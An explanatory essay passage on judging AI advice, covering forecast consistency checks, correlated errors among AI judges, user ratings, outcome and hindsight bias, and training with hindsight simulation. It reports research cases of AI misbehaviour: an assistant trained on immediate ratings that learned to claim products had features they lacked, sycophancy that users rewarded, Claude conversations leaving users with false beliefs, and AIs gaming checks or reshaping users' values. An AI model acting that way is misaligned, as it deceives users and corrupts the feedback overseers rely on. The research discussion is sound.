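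Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so the results don't show that specialists are more likely to be right about the long-term dangers of AI. Specialists did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple prediction that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

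The institute also checked whether people who did well on the near-term questions held particular views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far don't favour either side of the long-term debate.

They don't show that near-term skill is irrelevant either. Luck affects a score based on 38 questions, especially when several of them depend on the same surprise about AI, and that noise hides real correlations. Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief in a long-term risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The expected correlation in the data is then

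0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15,

which a study of 169 people would detect only about half the time. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will give a better test, though still one that covers only eight years.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

An evaluator can find some errors in long-range forecasts without outcomes or panels by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. Suppose an AI gives Ruth a 60% chance of being content at the hospital and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of not being content. A trader who could bet at those odds would sell one contract on each outcome, for 60 cents and 55 cents, with each contract paying $1 if its outcome occurred. Exactly one contract would pay out, so the trader would keep 15 cents either way. *Consistency Checks for Language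 Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent an AI's forecasts are.

Other checks involve more questions. If the AI gives the hospital an 80% chance of keeping its funding, and Ruth a 75% chance of being content if it does, then the chance of both must be 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on AI models from 2024. Even o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time. (Answers of 50% and 60% counted as a failure.)

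The researchers then compared inconsistency with accuracy on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, as in the funding example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
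| Errors on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

More consistent models do tend to be more accurate, but as with scores in simulated worlds, consistency may measure little beyond a forecaster's general ability. The last row shows that a model's exam results, which have nothing to do with forecasting, predicted its accuracy almost as well as all ten checks combined. (A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66.) The conditional check looks more useful, but it is the best of ten checks tried on only a handful of models, so its result will be partly luck.

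One plausible reason some checks are more informative than others is that a forecaster that answers "50%" to everything passes the negation check perfectly but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 25%, not 50%.

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Suppose an AI has read an outdated report and gives the hospital a 95% chance of keeping its funding, when the true chance is 50%. It correctly gives Ruth an 80% chance of being content if the funding continues, so it puts the chance of both at 76%. These answers are consistent, and no trader could make a certain profit from them, but the true chance of both is 40%. Only someone who knew about the hospital's finances could find the mistake.

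### Making an AI consistent

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions and found many contradictions between its answers to related questions asked separately. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on simple consistency checks, perhaps because the checks compared the probabilities a model assigned to different outcomes of the same event.

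Correcting a contradiction is harder than finding it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. That is impossible, since anyone who wins by five has also won by one. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but the first forecast was right before the correction, so anyone who needed only that forecast is worse off.

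The results of real corrections were just as mixed. Two methods removed every contradiction, but asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts made the Brier score about 4% worse, while moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers made it 3% better. Yuan and colleagues did best by training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, which removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

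The evidence behind the forecasts therefore seems to matter more than the arithmetic. The small model also learned from questions that had already resolved, so its success does not show that this method could improve forecasts for 2100. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks that researchers can already use to compare forecasters on questions that resolve in 2028. They warn that an AI could learn to pass such checks without becoming more accurate.

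### When AI models agree

AI models could replace the human panels in reciprocal scoring. An evaluator could ask a dozen models about Ruth's two jobs and score each by how far its forecast is from the median of the others' forecasts, at almost no cost. This would work well if the models made different mistakes, but the available evidence suggests that they often make the same ones. That evidence comes mostly from questions with known answers rather than forecasts.

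*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

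Using one model to judge another causes a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overrated weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it could not credit right answers that it had missed. An AI adviser better than the panel scoring it would face the same disadvantage as Jo.

The damage depends on both the error rates and the correlation between errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. The chance that both accept a false claim is

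p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 8.8%. In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Pairing models from different families barely helped. In one analysis, based on the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, it did not lower the rate.

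Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges carried only about as much independent information as two. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of n judges has errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, that is 9/4.52, or about two.

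Checking models' answers for consistency as well as agreement catches some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, one of those answers must be wrong and both models gave it. An evaluator can see this without knowing which number is larger. But if both models say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. Such checks on the models' answers caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test.

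Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one model gives Ruth an 80% chance of being content at the hospital and another gives her 50%, at least one must be off by 15 points or more. She could then ask both for their reasons, and might discover that only one had information about the hospital's funding.

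## Asking people afterwards whether the advice was good

A panel of AI models can only predict how content Ruth will be at the hospital. In five years she will know, and an evaluator could ask her whether the advice was good. Her answer would be a retrospective judgment, which is a verdict someone gives after living with the result or learning more about it. Developers already collect verdicts from users on a huge scale through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers, though people can press these long before they know how the advice turned out.

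### Good marks for risky conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined which conversations with Claude get good ratings. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. To protect privacy, they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the transcripts and score each risk from none to severe. In a check on 50 conversations, its score matched a human's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

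Severe risks were rare in a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software.

The researchers studied ratings from 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users had pressed one of the buttons. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk and across subject areas.

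Timing may explain part of the difference. Risky conversations and positive ratings both became more common over the period, so a disproportionate share of the risky conversations came from months when users gave higher ratings overall. This can explain only a few points, since even in the best months just 83.7% of ratings were positive. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

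A risky conversation is also not necessarily harmful. In one of the researchers' invented examples, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me". In one reply, the AI orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. In another, it gives much the same advice but ends by asking what seems doable. A model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored the first reply much higher, and many tired people would prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

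### A few hundred regrets

Ratings were substantially below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A transcript counted as a case of regret only if it showed that the user had taken a specific action because of the AI and then regretted it, resented it or recognized that it did not reflect their own judgment. Regret about relying too much on the AI counted, but a choice that merely turned out badly did not.

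Claude Opus 4.5 found such regret in about 270 of the December conversations (0.018%). In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were attracted to messages that Claude drafted or helped them write. Some said afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

The low ratings in these cases are weak evidence that ratings detect bad advice. The model found the cases by selecting for complaints about the AI's influence, and people who complain in words will also tend to press thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues give much the same explanation. They also report low ratings for users who disowned moral judgments they had taken from Claude, which is puzzling because they say elsewhere that they found no examples.

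The researchers consider 270 a likely underestimate, since someone who regrets a message a month later may never return to the same conversation to say so. But it could also include many false alarms. About 13,200 conversations had at least a moderate risk of distorted action. If the model wrongly reported regret in 1% of them, it would produce

0.01 × 13,200 = 132 false cases,

or about half the total. The researchers had only a handful of real examples on which to check the regret detector.

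More worryingly, users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed. Users can't mark down errors they haven't noticed, so ratings are least reliable when the AI has successfully misled them.

### Why flattery scores well

When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it was most often by agreeing too readily with what they already thought. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives more direct evidence that people reward this. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or did not. Those who were flattered became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the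 answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again.

The other person in the conflict might have rated the advice very differently. A record of satisfied users leaves out everyone else the advice affects, which matters a lot for advice about marriages and colleagues.

### Judging the decision by its result

Waiting until the consequences are known would expose some flattery but introduce other errors. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that a bypass operation could relieve. The operation would also raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the man had survived and −0.05 when told that he had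 died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Seven of the last eight students said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but these seven showed the bias too. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a larger replication of this experiment with 692 people online.

Learning how the rejected option would have turned out does not remove the bias. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 people rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30.

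| The man's choice | What he learned | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| $200 for certain | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |

In every case, the raters knew what would have happened under the other choice, and this distorted their verdicts. If Ruth heard that the software company had collapsed, she would probably think better of the AI's advice to join the hospital, even if the collapse was pure bad luck.

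It is reasonable to learn something from a result when the judge does not know what the adviser knew. The mistake is to learn too much. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be a good adviser, whose recommendations succeed 60% of the time, or a poor one, whose recommendations succeed 50% of the time. After one failure, the chance that it is the good one should fall only from 50% to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 44%.

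### Thinking that it was obvious all along

Because of hindsight bias, people also tend to remember an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes the original experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, even though they were told to judge from the same facts.

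Some groups read a false ending, and it had the same effect. The estimated probability of a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who thought it had. Across four stories and 24 comparisons, giving an ending always raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 points. In a further experiment, students who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending still overestimated what they would have known.

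FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, one from 2025. The size of the original effect is therefore a rough guide at best.

Hindsight bias could make a user blame an AI for a risk that it described correctly. Suppose the AI told Ruth that the hospital had a 30% chance of losing its funding, and she would have refused the job if the risk were above 35%. The hospital then loses its funding. If she now remembers the risk as 41%, she will conclude that the AI should have advised her against the job. A dated record of the original forecast would guard against this mistake.

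### Liking what one chose

Other errors favour the adviser. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women rate eight household products, let each choose one of two as a gift, and asked for new ratings. On average, ratings rose for the chosen product and fell for the rejected one. If Ruth's view of her job options shifts in the same way, she will credit the AI for satisfaction she would have found at either company.

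Brehm's design exaggerates how much choosing changes people's ratings. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, point out that ratings are noisy and that a choice reveals something about what a person already liked. A woman who gives a toaster and a radio the same rating but picks the toaster probably liked it slightly more already, so her next ratings are likely to favor it even if choosing changed nothing.

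Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, avoided this problem by having people choose between holiday destinations blindly, so that existing preferences could not guide them. People still rated a destination higher afterwards if they believed they had chosen it, but not if a computer had chosen it. An AI that helps Ruth decide may therefore get better reviews than one that decides for her, even if she ends up in the same job.

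No single correction can remove all these errors, because they push ratings in opposite directions and the balance will differ from one user to the next. People rate good advice lower after a bad result, and they rate bad advice higher when they are attached to the choice they made.

### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

Ratings also shape the advice itself, because developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, an AI can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see the likely consequences before they rate the advice.

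Their main test was a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The assistant can see the features of each, but the customer has to ask. In training, the procedure has four steps:

1. A simulated customer, played by another language model, talks to the assistant.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The simulation reveals whether the product meets the requirement.
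4. The customer compares this experience with a second one and says which was better, and the assistant learns from the preference.

The researchers also trained assistants in the usual way, without the third step. They scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

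One small model trained on immediate ratings achieved almost perfect satisfaction, 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true value of −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true value to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained in these two ways. Each person rated the assistant right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

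| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for reading a track record. People could not tell the misleading assistant from the honest one before they knew the result. Their immediate ratings correlated with the true value of their decisions when they used the honest assistant, but not significantly when they used the misleading one. A question that is useful for measuring one adviser can therefore be useless for another that has learned to score well on it.

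### When the simulation is wrong

The method works because the AI's answer affects the simulated consequences only through what the customer does. Telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution may lead to a sale, but it does not change the television that arrives. The method works even if the simulator makes mistakes. When the small assistant model simulated the consequences itself, less accurately than the larger model, the true value was still positive, at 0.12.

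An inaccurate simulator removes the AI's reason to deceive, but it can still teach bad advice. Suppose people like Ruth would be content 60% of the time at the hospital and 70% of the time at the software company, but the simulator puts the software company at 50% because it overestimates how often young companies fail. An AI trained on its results would learn to recommend the hospital, and could do so honestly. In the shopping test, checking a product against a list of features was enough to find the consequence. Nobody has such a list for careers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex decisions with several stages will need more than a simple simulation.

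The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, for an idealized rater, hindsight feedback approaches the ideal as the simulated period grows. How fast it does so depends on the discount factor β, which also appears in the life cycle model of saving. If the future has no fixed end, the years after the first n carry a share βⁿ of the total weight. With β = 0.95, a simulation of Ruth's first three years would leave out

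0.95³ ≈ 86%

of what might matter to her, and one of ten years would leave out about 60%.

Outcome bias does less damage in training than in a verdict on a single decision, because lucky and unlucky results average out over thousands of simulations. What remains is the raters' attitude to risk. In Baron and Hershey's example, the gamble would earn an average rating of

0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7,

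while the certain $200 would earn 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 ≈ 10.5. An AI trained on these ratings would recommend the $200, although the gamble pays $240 on average. That is good advice for a cautious person and poor advice for someone who faces many such choices and wants the most money.

### By her own lights

Despite these faults, the case for asking the person concerned is strong, and it is the same case that supports well-being surveys. A panel of careers experts could agree that Ruth had made excellent progress while she was miserable, and they would be wrong about what matters. Sharma and colleagues similarly describe values as something each person must discover for themselves.

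Under this argument, Ruth is the final authority on how she feels and what she cares about, but not on how she would have felt at the software company or whether the AI weighed the evidence well. "Are you content with your job?" is therefore a better question than "Was the advice good?", because to answer the second she has to estimate an outcome she never saw. In a randomized trial, evaluators can ask people who did and did not get the advice whether they are content, and compare the answers.

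### When the advice changes the judge

The case for asking Ruth is weaker if the advice has changed what she values. Suppose she cares about interesting work and free evenings. The hospital scores 5 for work and 8 for evenings, and the software company scores 9 and 4. When she asks the AI, she gives work a weight of 0.6 and evenings a weight of 0.4. After many conversations about balance and a few years among colleagues who go home at five, her weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

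| | Hospital | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| By her original values | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| By her later values | 7.1 | 5.5 |

She now thanks the AI for its advice, but the advice was wrong by the values she had when she asked for it. If she had joined the software company and kept those values, she would have been satisfied there too, so she could have been grateful for a recommendation to take either job.

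Ruth's original values do not automatically deserve priority over her later ones. People learn what matters to them from experience, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices, such as having a child, change people in ways they cannot properly assess beforehand. Ruth may have overrated interesting work because she had never had a free evening. But giving priority to her later values would reward an AI for changing its users until they approved of whatever it had recommended.

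To try to separate learning from distortion, Sharma and colleagues count a value as distorted only if the user took it from the AI and later regretted it because of the AI's influence. This respects the user's authority, but it cannot detect influence so complete that the user never regrets it. With false beliefs, an outsider can at least check the facts. The researchers found no distorted values in the December conversations, which is consistent with Claude never changing anyone's values improperly, but also with it doing so without anyone noticing.

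It would be better for an evaluator to ask Ruth to write down her priorities before she gets any advice. Years later, the evaluator could score her job by those priorities and by her current ones. If the same job comes out ahead both times, the change in her values does not affect the verdict. If the results conflict, the evaluator could show her how the AI had argued and ask whether she still endorses the way her mind changed. Her answer would mean more if she learned, for example, that the AI had praised free evenings to everyone, whatever they had said they wanted. Even then, the advice would have helped to shape the person answering, so the evaluator should report both scores.

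### Judges who do not know the ending

An evaluator can avoid outcome bias and hindsight bias by giving judges only what the adviser knew at the time. Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. On this view, the ideal judge of the advice Ruth received would read her questions and the AI's reasoning but never learn what happened to her. The physicians who graded clinical notes at Penda Health worked roughly this way.

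Judges who don't know the result can still be swayed by persuasive writing. An AI could present a weak recommendation with a careful list of pros and cons, and a judge who reads only the argument may be as impressed as the user was. Judges can also miss a false premise, as consistency checks do, and revealing the error may take the results of many similar forecasts.

An experiment could test whether judges grade advice better when they know how it turned out. Researchers would collect a sample of past recommendations from each of several AI advisers. Some judges, chosen at random, would see only the reasoning behind each recommendation, and the rest would also see the result. The researchers would then check which group's grades better predicted how well each adviser's next few hundred clients fared. Judges who knew the results would probably be reacting mostly to luck if they saw only one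 case per adviser, but with hundreds of cases they might do better, because they could see which kinds of confident argument kept leading to bad results.
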